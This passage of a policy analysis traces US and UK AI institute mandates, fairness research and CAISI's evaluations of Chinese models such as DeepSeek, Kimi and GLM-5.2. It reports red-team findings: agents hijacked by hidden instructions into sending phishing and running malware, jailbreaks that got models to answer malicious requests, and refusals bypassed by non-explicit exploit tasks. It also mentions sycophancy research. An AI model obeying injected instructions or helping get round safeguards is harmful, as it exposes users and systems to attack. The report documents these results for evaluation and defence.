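| Adversaries' systems | Look for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malign influence; compare capabilities and adoption | Leads |
| Recruitment | Hire leading AI researchers | One of several employers |
| National security tests | Build, maintain and update evaluations | Partner of security agencies and research institutions |

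CAISI clearly leads only four of these: the two on foreign systems, the tests of frontier models and the twice-yearly meetings. Much of the rest is advice or shared work on security. Only the meetings have a timetable, and the White House attached no budget to any of the items. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on national security evaluations but pointed out that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* also welcomed the emphasis on tests led by CAISI.

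The White House justified testing American models as well as Chinese ones on the grounds that American companies were ahead, so their models would probably show what foreign adversaries would soon have. It also wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". This wording is more speculative than Lutnick's "demonstrable risks" and leaves more room for tests of dangers that have not yet appeared.

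The programme on interpretability and control went further beyond the June statement. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces its answers. The White House wanted research on both partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The programme brought back some of the concern with autonomy that Lutnick had left out, although DARPA would lead it.

Political bias also returned as a concern, in a different form. CAISI was to test Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, while a separate executive order issued the same day directed agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. According to the House Science Committee, developers could help show compliance by releasing information such as evaluations. The administration was therefore seeking evidence about the political slant of American models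 too, but through government purchasing. It also told NIST, without naming CAISI, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework.

### Whether the mission continued

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called the conversion "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcoming the focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation, and risks from both domestic and foreign models. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* also found the body's main role "more or less the same". MeriTalk reported that Lutnick had indicated he would not abandon safety concerns, though his published statement contains no such promise.

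Carson's description fits the guidelines, the unclassified tests and the cooperation with security agencies, all of which the institute was already working on. It also fits CAISI's role as industry's contact point. It fits the comparison of American and foreign systems and the search for backdoors less well, and it leaves out the instruction to oppose foreign regulation. ARI wanted Congress to give CAISI enough resources and authority, so it had a reason to present the work as something both parties already supported.

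Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argued that the government had moved from reducing long-term risks to prioritizing innovation, speed and global competition. They thought a focus on security would be easier to measure but might be too narrow. They also linked the change to OpenAI, which in March had asked the White House to "reimagine" the institute as a single "front door" to government.

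The request from OpenAI is weak evidence, because Biden had made the institute industry's primary contact five months earlier. The analysis of 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan is not much stronger. In that analysis, 41% of submissions from large technology companies supported faster development with fewer restraints, while close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on public interest, responsible AI and safety. But people who choose to comment are not a representative sample of the public, and the consultation covered AI policy as a whole.

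Lutnick's own list supports their argument better. CAISI was now to measure international competition, and to resist foreign partners' regulation rather than work with them on common rules. Autonomy and civil rights were no longer listed as subjects for testing. Dropping civil rights may have had little effect on the institute's tests, since its guidance on misuse had already excluded bias and discrimination, and Biden left office three months after ordering the institute to address them. Dropping autonomy was a bigger change because Biden had specifically told the institute to test whether models could carry out malicious behaviour on their own.

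CAISI still had orders to test the most advanced American models, and the Action Plan gave it more evaluation work seven weeks after Lutnick's statement. "Speed over scrutiny", as Carvão and his colleagues put it, is therefore too strong a description of the new mandate. But CAISI could not make developers act on the results. The law firm Steptoe noted that CAISI could not issue regulations, but that its findings might lead other agencies to do so.

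The size of the programme was also uncertain. ARI said that Trump's budget proposal maintained funding for AI research, while Axios said that he had proposed cuts to NIST. Both could be true, since NIST could protect its AI work and cut elsewhere. CAISI also lacked the protection of a mandate from Congress. The House Science Committee had passed a bill in 2024 to authorise a similar centre, but Lutnick was able to rewrite the institute's tasks in a press statement, and the administration renamed the body again in autumn 2026.

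## Fairness, synthetic media and social harms: the work that lost a sponsor

Kyle and Lutnick both left discrimination out of what they wanted tested, but neither announced the end of any particular research programme. The table tracks four pieces of work from 2024, none of which has a documented end date.

| Work | Money | Last dated output | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, NIST's tests of AI in use | Internal NIST programme; growth depended on "available resources" | Planning manual, September 2026 | Continued, more slowly than planned |
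| NIST AI 100-4, on synthetic content | Guidance, not a grant scheme | Final version, November 2024 | Completed; follow-up unclear |
| Research pledges on synthetic content | More than $11 million | Announcement, November 2024 | Unclear |
| AISI's societal impacts work | Part of AISI's budget, plus 20 outside grants | Paper on sycophancy, April 2026 | Renamed and continued, without bias |

Above all, officials lost interest in whether AI systems treat some groups of people worse than others. American officials kept asking for tests of "bias", but they increasingly meant political bias.

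### ARIA, NIST's tests of AI in use

Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) is a NIST programme for measuring what happens when people use an AI application. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that NIST wanted the programme because a benchmark can show that a model produces a certain output, but the harm also depends on whether anyone sees that output, believes it and acts on it. The document names harmful bias as one of the risks that accuracy scores miss.

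NIST tests each application in three ways. It sends a fixed set of prompts to check the capabilities the developer claims, red-teamers try to make the application break its rules, and field testers use it as ordinary customers would. Annotators then label all the conversations in the same way, and the human testers fill in questionnaires. NIST combines the results into a score out of 10, the Contextual Robustness Index, where a higher score means more risk.

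NIST wrote in its FAQ that the ARIA programme partly fulfilled the benchmarking assignment in Biden's Executive Order 14110 and would inform the US AI Safety Institute's work. Trump revoked the order a month after Schwartz and colleagues finished their design. NIST still completed the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reported on the pilot that November.

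The pilot used harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. In one, red-teamers tried to extract plot spoilers for a television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. In another, they tried to make a travel adviser state falsehoods with confidence. In a third, which stood in for harmful bias, they tried to make a meal planner suggest ingredients that a user had ruled out. The scripted prompts for this task included requests for people with nut allergies and coeliac disease.

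NIST's full report (2025) gives example scores for the meal planner of 6.30 on the scripted prompts, 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 with ordinary users. The scripted prompts therefore exposed more risk than the red-teamers or ordinary users did. The meal planner's overall score was also 6.30, and in all three published examples the overall score equals the worst of the three results. Labelling was difficult, and annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules in 111 (15%) of the 741 judgements that NIST listed as uncalibrated.

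These scores do not measure fairness between groups. If a planner puts peanuts in a recipe for someone with a nut allergy, that mistake does not show whether the planner ignores Muslim or Hindu dietary rules more often than other people's. To find that out, NIST would have to vary the user's described background and compare the error rates. Instead, it broke down the example scores by type of test and by question. The Trump administration did not cause this, since NIST designed the pilot in 2024.

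The change of government may have affected the programme's pace. NIST had planned to add more risks and stand-ins in spring 2025, according to an explainer carried by AFCEA, a defence-technology association. Schwartz and colleagues had also suggested that the programme might eventually cover workforce effects if resources allowed. The November 2025 report still covered only the original three tasks.

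But NIST is still developing ARIA. In May 2026 it announced that outside organisations would help develop its tools, and NIST's publications list includes a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, dated 18 September 2026. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes plans to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. An agency worried about discrimination could presumably use ARIA to look for it, but the agency would have to initiate that work itself.

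### Synthetic content

Synthetic content is text, images, sound or video that AI has made or altered. Researchers evaluate defences against it by testing how often a detector misses a fake, how often it flags a genuine photograph, and whether an image's watermark survives cropping or compression.

NIST released the final version of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4) on 20 November 2024 and described it as its first guidance report on the subject (NIST, 2025). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies from several countries, began its first meeting the same day, in San Francisco. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that the network was announcing more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The US AI Safety Institute described the subject as one of its priorities in NIST's call to researchers, *Frontier Research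 on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*.

NIST had therefore finished the guidance before Trump took office. The word "first" suggested that more reports would follow. But two months after NIST finished the guidance, Trump revoked the order that had prompted it, and none of the six tasks Lutnick gave CAISI in June mentioned synthetic content.

It is unclear what happened to the $11 million. The network announced it jointly, so a change of policy in Washington would not necessarily have stopped all of it. The pledge is good evidence of what the governments wanted in November 2024, but not of what they later funded.

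In Britain, some research on synthetic media gained a sponsor after the renaming, when AISI and the Home Office began working on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. That work covers synthetic media as a means of committing a crime. It does not cover the wider question of whether the public can tell what is real.

### AISI's social research after the renaming

Fortune reported in February 2025 that AISI would no longer focus on bias or on AI-fuelled disinformation. The claim about disinformation was overstated, since AISI's May 2025 agenda still included the mass spread of AI-generated content.

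AISI also carried out the studies of persuasion and emotional attachment it had promised. In her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen described her AISI team's experiments with nearly 100,000 people. Frontier models showed increases of 12 to 16 percentage points in persuasiveness. In longitudinal studies, participants sought an AI companion's company more but enjoyed it less. Attachment was strongest when the companion was moderately relationship-seeking. Emotional conversations with AI brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

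Gausen concluded that if a company rewards a chatbot for replies that people like at the time, it may select for features that harm those people later. A benchmark that scores one reply at a time would miss this, so the government needs researchers who can follow the same people for weeks. Few of AISI's other subjects need that kind of study.

AISI published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. Another of its reports covered emotional reliance and found that one in three people use AI for emotional support, according to Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support*. Researchers also looked at a Reddit community about AI companions with more than two million members. When the chatbots went down, some users described anxiety, depression and disturbed sleep. People who join such a forum are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, so the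 posts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The work continued into 2026. On 28 April, AISI announced a paper on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The paper found that how users phrase their input affects how sycophantic a model is. A week later, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that included research on societal resilience.

AISI wrote that its Societal Resilience team tracks the use of AI and gives the government risk assessments based on methods that include threat modelling and data scraping. AISI also paid for outside work in this area through the systemic safety programme it had started in 2024. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each to protect critical infrastructure and systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport.

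More of the "societal impacts" work therefore survived the renaming than Kyle's press release suggested. Psychological effects and manipulation were both on DSIT's list in 2023, and AISI now studies them with far larger samples than most university laboratories could afford. A researcher who studies whether chatbots make people lonely can still find a sponsor there. Discrimination was also on the list, but AISI has no comparable programme for it, so a researcher who studies whether chatbots give worse advice to people with foreign names would have to look elsewhere.

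### The consortium's new instructions

The clearest sign that US officials no longer wanted fairness research was a revised version of the research agreement that set the terms of NIST's cooperation with members of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. According to Biometric Update, NIST sent members the new version in early March 2025.

According to Smith (2025), who drew on a report in Wired, the old agreement had encouraged members to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs. She wrote that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

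Both accounts are second-hand, and they differ on where the three terms appeared. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had told scientists to remove them from their objectives, while Smith placed them in a list of skills. Removing fairness from the objectives would take the subject off the consortium's programme, whereas removing it from a list of skills would discourage specialists from joining but still let members work on it. Smith's account is safer to rely on because it is more specific about where the words appeared.

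Even on that reading, NIST was telling more than 280 organisations which kinds of expertise it no longer valued. In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, gave it a new focus on innovation and adoption, and asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes. It also set up six task groups. One revives the old consortium's work on chemical and biological security, but none has fairness or synthetic media as its main subject.

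The closest program to this work is Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), which NIST runs with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Despite the mention of bias in the name, the problems NIST lists are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The stated aim is to make language models useful for intelligence analysis. Misinformation research therefore has a public sponsor again, but it is meant to protect intelligence analysts rather than voters or job applicants.

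### From unequal errors to political slant

Smith called the new agreement short-sighted and argued that bias in AI is a scientific matter, not an ideological one. Her argument is strongest where researchers can check a model's decisions against the facts.

Suppose a government office uses a model to screen benefit claims, and 100 eligible people apply from each of two ethnic groups. The model wrongly rejects 5 people from the first group and 20 from the second, a gap of 15 percentage points in the error rate. People may disagree about how large a gap is tolerable, but the office can check each rejection against the eligibility rules.

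Suppose a tester asks the same model for 100 essays defending left-wing policies and 100 defending right-wing ones. The model writes 95 of the first set and 80 of the second. The gap is again 15 points, but the tester has no rulebook for matching left-wing policies fairly with right-wing ones. If the tester had chosen milder right-wing policies, the gap might have disappeared. A model can also pass this test and still reject four times as many eligible people from one group as from the other.

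Factual questions create a different difficulty. If ten disputed questions have known answers, and seven support one party's claims while three support the other's, a model that answers all ten correctly agrees with the first party 70% of the time. A tester who counts agreement will call it slanted, yet the model would have to get two answers wrong to agree with each party equally often. The tester could instead check whether the model makes more mistakes when the truth favours one party than when it favours the other. This applies the method from the benefits office to political parties, but it works only for questions that have a correct answer.

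These problems matter because Trump's July 2025 order on federal purchasing (Executive Order 14319) sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presented the order as protection from output biased by diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) at the expense of accuracy. If officials measure neutrality by counting agreement, the two principles can conflict.

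On 11 December, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, sent agencies instructions for applying the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) addressed language models, but agencies were also to use the guidance for other generative tools, such as image and voice generators. Axios, in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), found the guidance less political than the order and closer to how the government treats high-risk contracts. National security systems were exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow the guidance there too.

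Hickok (2026) objected that the guidance let vendors evaluate their own systems and did too little to scrutinise existing contracts. The essay example shows the problem with self-evaluation, since a vendor that chooses the pairs of policies can strongly influence the result. The guidance created demand for evidence of neutrality but little demand for independent research on how to measure it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies and has a testing partnership with CAISI, proposed to do some of the testing itself. In March, it circulated *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for AI contracts. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the clause would let the government assess a contractor's system at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", using benchmarks it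 would not disclose.

AISI had also kept its methods confidential, but its tests had no pass mark. A contractor could lose business over a GSA result, and would struggle to dispute the finding or correct the fault without knowing the test.

Baker Botts also warned that the clause might discourage the older kind of bias testing, which checks for unequal treatment. GSA gave DEI as an example of "ideological dogmas", so officials might treat a company's use of such tests as forbidden ideology. Yet state laws increasingly require companies that deploy AI to run them. These laws create demand for fairness testing but do not fund research into better methods.

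But the draft did not ban those tests. According to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, contractors would have had to document their methods for testing bias. The risk was in how an official might interpret the documents.

In another part of the draft, GSA sought to stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) replied that such policies include rules against demographic profiling and discriminatory inference, such as guessing someone's ethnicity in order to treat them differently. Under the draft, a refusal that a safety tester would record as a success might have counted as a breach of contract.

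GSA delayed the clause and issued a revised draft in June. The law firm Jenner & Block found that the revision no longer named DEI, which weakens the fear that officials would treat demographic testing as ideology. But contractors would now have to ensure that a system met the principles, whereas the March version required only "commercial efforts" to do so. A careful contractor would now want a reliable test of political slant. CAISI had already published a narrow one, which measures how often Chinese models agree with Communist Party positions.

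## Evaluations of Chinese models, 2025 to 2026

CAISI published its first report on Chinese models on 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the AI Action Plan put it in charge of testing them. It had published four more by late July 2026, the last jointly with AISI.

| Models | Published | Capability | Cost | Agent hijacking | Safeguards | Party narratives | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
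| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Cyber only | No | No | Yes | No | No |

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered nearly everything Lutnick had asked for in June. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. Its lead was widest in software engineering and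 cyber, where it solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI found that one American model performed at a similar level to DeepSeek at 35% lower cost on average across 13 benchmarks, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. It also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow the malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. NIST's announcement gives this ratio without the two rates behind it, so it does not show how often the attacks worked. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.

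Lutnick concluded that the report shows "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The researchers were more careful, describing their findings as preliminary and limited to the domains they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI had tested one Chinese company's models, which is not enough to support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

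The December report was much shorter. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November, on eight benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI called Kimi the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Most of the scores fit that description. Both models got 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, far below GPT-5's 73.5%. Kimi got 56.2% in software engineering and DeepSeek got 54.8%. But Kimi led DeepSeek by 14 points on a second cyber benchmark, CVE-Bench, and narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems.

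CAISI also counted downloads in both reports. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, the month R1 came out. Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after its release, had only 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as R1 had a month after its own. These counts are a rough guide to adoption, since one downloaded copy may serve millions of customers or none.

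### The Communist Party alignment score

Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to check Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points and censorship. In September, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American models did. In December, CAISI reported a "CCP alignment score", which it defined as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with when answering a question from CAISI's set.

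CAISI scores each answer by the percentage of its flagged talking points that the answer contains, then averages the percentages over all its questions. If CAISI has flagged four talking points for a question about Taiwan and the model's answer contains one, the model gets 25% for that question. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi scored 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who used only English would have missed most of the effect, but an American company whose customers write in English would care mainly about the English score.

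An average score of 26% could mean that nearly every answer contains about a quarter of the flagged points, or that a quarter of the answers contain all of them and the rest none. CAISI presented the score as a measure of censorship, but a model that refuses to discuss a subject repeats no talking points, so it would score low unless CAISI counts refusals as agreement.

Some talking points may also be true. CAISI partly dealt with this by running the same questions on GPT-5, since a true talking point should raise an American model's score too. The gap between the models is therefore better evidence of slant than either score alone. The December scores are not comparable with the September scores because CAISI had expanded its set of questions and flagged narratives.

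The Kimi K2 Thinking report came out the day after Vought told agencies how to judge the neutrality of the models they buy. None of the three later reports in the table includes the alignment score. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report of May 2026 covered only capability and cost, so CAISI did not simply replace the score with security tests. In July, CAISI brought back the tests of hijacking and safeguards but not the alignment score, and it gave no reason. The White House had asked it to publish such results only "as appropriate", so CAISI may still be collecting them. Without published scores, outside researchers cannot tell whether newer Chinese models are more or less censored than Kimi K2 Thinking.

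### How CAISI measured a lag of 8 months

In the May report, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated but lagged behind the American frontier by about 8 months. CAISI used nine benchmarks from five domains, including two of its own on programming and hacking.

PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI scores the new version by the share of hidden tests it passes. The benchmark is not public. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver usually has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI took the challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests abstract reasoning with puzzles that the foundation has shown to few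 outsiders.

The table gives the percentages from the May report, with GLM-5.2's results from July in the last column.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
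| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 | Not tested |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 | Not stated |

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it rented, using the developer's recommended settings. For tasks that require a model to act as an agent, it used a standard agent from Inspect, the library AISI had released in 2024. It also capped how much text each model could process. Text the model wrote counted in full toward the cap, and text it read counted for much less.

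The overall score comes from item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, which allows a fairer comparison than percentages when one student sits a harder exam than another. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

In the one-parameter version that CAISI uses, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

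p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e<sup>θ − δ</sup>. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capabilities.

CAISI converts θ into points, with each additional 400 points multiplying a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, a difference of 460, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14, times as high. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time.

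The odds ratio of 14 is higher than the one calculated from benchmark scores because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. On CTF-Archive, scores of 71% and 32% give an odds ratio of only about five. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, with difficulties of 400, 800 and 1200 points. DeepSeek would solve them 91%, 50% and 9% of the time, for an average of 50%. GPT-5.5 would solve them 99%, 93% and 59% of the time, for an average of 84%. GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times better on every task, but the ratio calculated from the two averages is only about five.

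To convert the gap in scores into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It fits one straight line through the American models that set a new record for their country and another through the Chinese models that did the same, then measures the time between the lines. The American line reaches a given score roughly 8 months before the Chinese one. A direct comparison gives the same result, because DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out about 8 months earlier.

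The figure measures how long ago American models reached DeepSeek's present level, not how long DeepSeek will take to reach GPT-5.5's. If GPT-5 also had about 800 points, the American frontier gained roughly 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and another 260 in the two months to GPT-5.5. Gaining 460 points would take about 14 months at the first pace and less than four at the second. A sudden American jump can therefore leave a Chinese model much further behind in points while the lag in months stays the same.

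### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. In the full report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI compared its overall capabilities with those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities with those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Measured by release dates, GLM-5.2 was six months behind GPT-5.2 overall and four months behind Opus 4.6 in cyber.

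The fall in the gap from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up, because CAISI had changed the tests. It no longer used ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. It now based the overall comparison on cyber, software, science and mathematics.

CAISI had also added ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI awards credit for 16 steps, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users.

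GLM-5.2's security results were better than DeepSeek's had been in 2025. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks against GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to generate new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how the tester worded the request. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved building working attacks but gave no openly malicious instruction. The second result is more worrying because a real attacker has no reason to reveal bad intentions.

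GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. Unlike AISI in its 2024 tests, CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct. CAISI added that all these results understate how easily someone could misuse the model, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusal training.

### How fair the comparison is

The developers reported better results for their own models than CAISI did. DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. That implies a lag of about two months, compared with an estimated eight months on the benchmarks CAISI chose. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

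In the May report, CAISI responded to the suspicion of bias by saying that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them based on results. This rules out running 50 tests and publishing the nine that make DeepSeek look worst, but it does not show whether the five domains were the right ones. CAISI gave each domain equal weight. In science and mathematics, DeepSeek was close to GPT-5.5 and beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five benchmarks, but it was far behind both models in cyber and abstract reasoning. A buyer who wanted a model for scientific questions could reasonably ignore the 8-month figure.

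Scores on the mathematics benchmarks are too close to 100% to distinguish strong models, so similar scores there are weak evidence that DeepSeek has caught up. But the uneven results are a problem for the scoring method, which gives each model a single capability number. Under that method, the higher-scoring model should have the better chance on every task, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 on every mathematics benchmark despite being 199 points behind overall. The overall score is a fair summary of CAISI's suite but a poor guide to particular tasks.

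PortBench raises a different objection, which is that outsiders cannot inspect it. There is a good reason to keep its tasks secret, since developers may train models on public ones, deliberately or accidentally. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on PortBench. Training on public benchmarks might explain the difference, but rewriting whole programs may also just be harder than fixing faults in existing ones. Researchers would need to know more about the tasks to decide between these explanations. In May, CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but its July report had only a short paragraph on it.

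The finding of a gap does not depend on PortBench, because DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which an outside foundation controls, and by 39 on CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as public. The CTF-Archive result is less reliable than it looks, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges on DeepSeek and estimated the full score with the item response model.

A tester can also make a rival's model look bad by running it badly. To check for errors in its set-up, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics benchmark. It also used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. These are good checks on question-answering, but they are less informative about long agent tasks, which can fail for reasons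 that don't arise in a multiple-choice test.

CAISI's treatment of safeguards in the GLM-5.2 report makes the American models look better in two ways. In the capability tests, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer layer of safeguards off, to measure the most they could do. In the safeguard tests, it ran Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with that layer on, as ordinary customers get them. Each choice makes sense for its own test, but the public cannot use a version of Opus 4.8 that has both the cyber score from the first test and the refusals from the second. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without any added layer, as a company hosting the model itself would, so its results may not apply to Z.ai's own service.

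Readers have a reason to be suspicious of CAISI's evaluations, because the head of its parent department said of the 2025 report that "American AI dominates". But some of its results favoured Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This reversed the most surprising finding of the 2025 report, and CAISI would have had little reason to publish it if it only wanted to promote American products.

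### The British estimate

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months. CAISI instead compares Chinese models with American ones, but the two open-weight models that AISI tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, were the same Chinese ones. AISI wanted to know how much time defenders have before attackers can download models that can do what only closed models can do today. CAISI was also asked to assess international competition, and the American lead over China is one measure of it.

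AISI uses a simpler method. It finds an earlier closed model that performed about as well as the model being tested and counts the months between their releases. It used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

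The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older, and the upper end of AISI's range comes from this gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cyber even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this test must therefore have been longer than the headline range.

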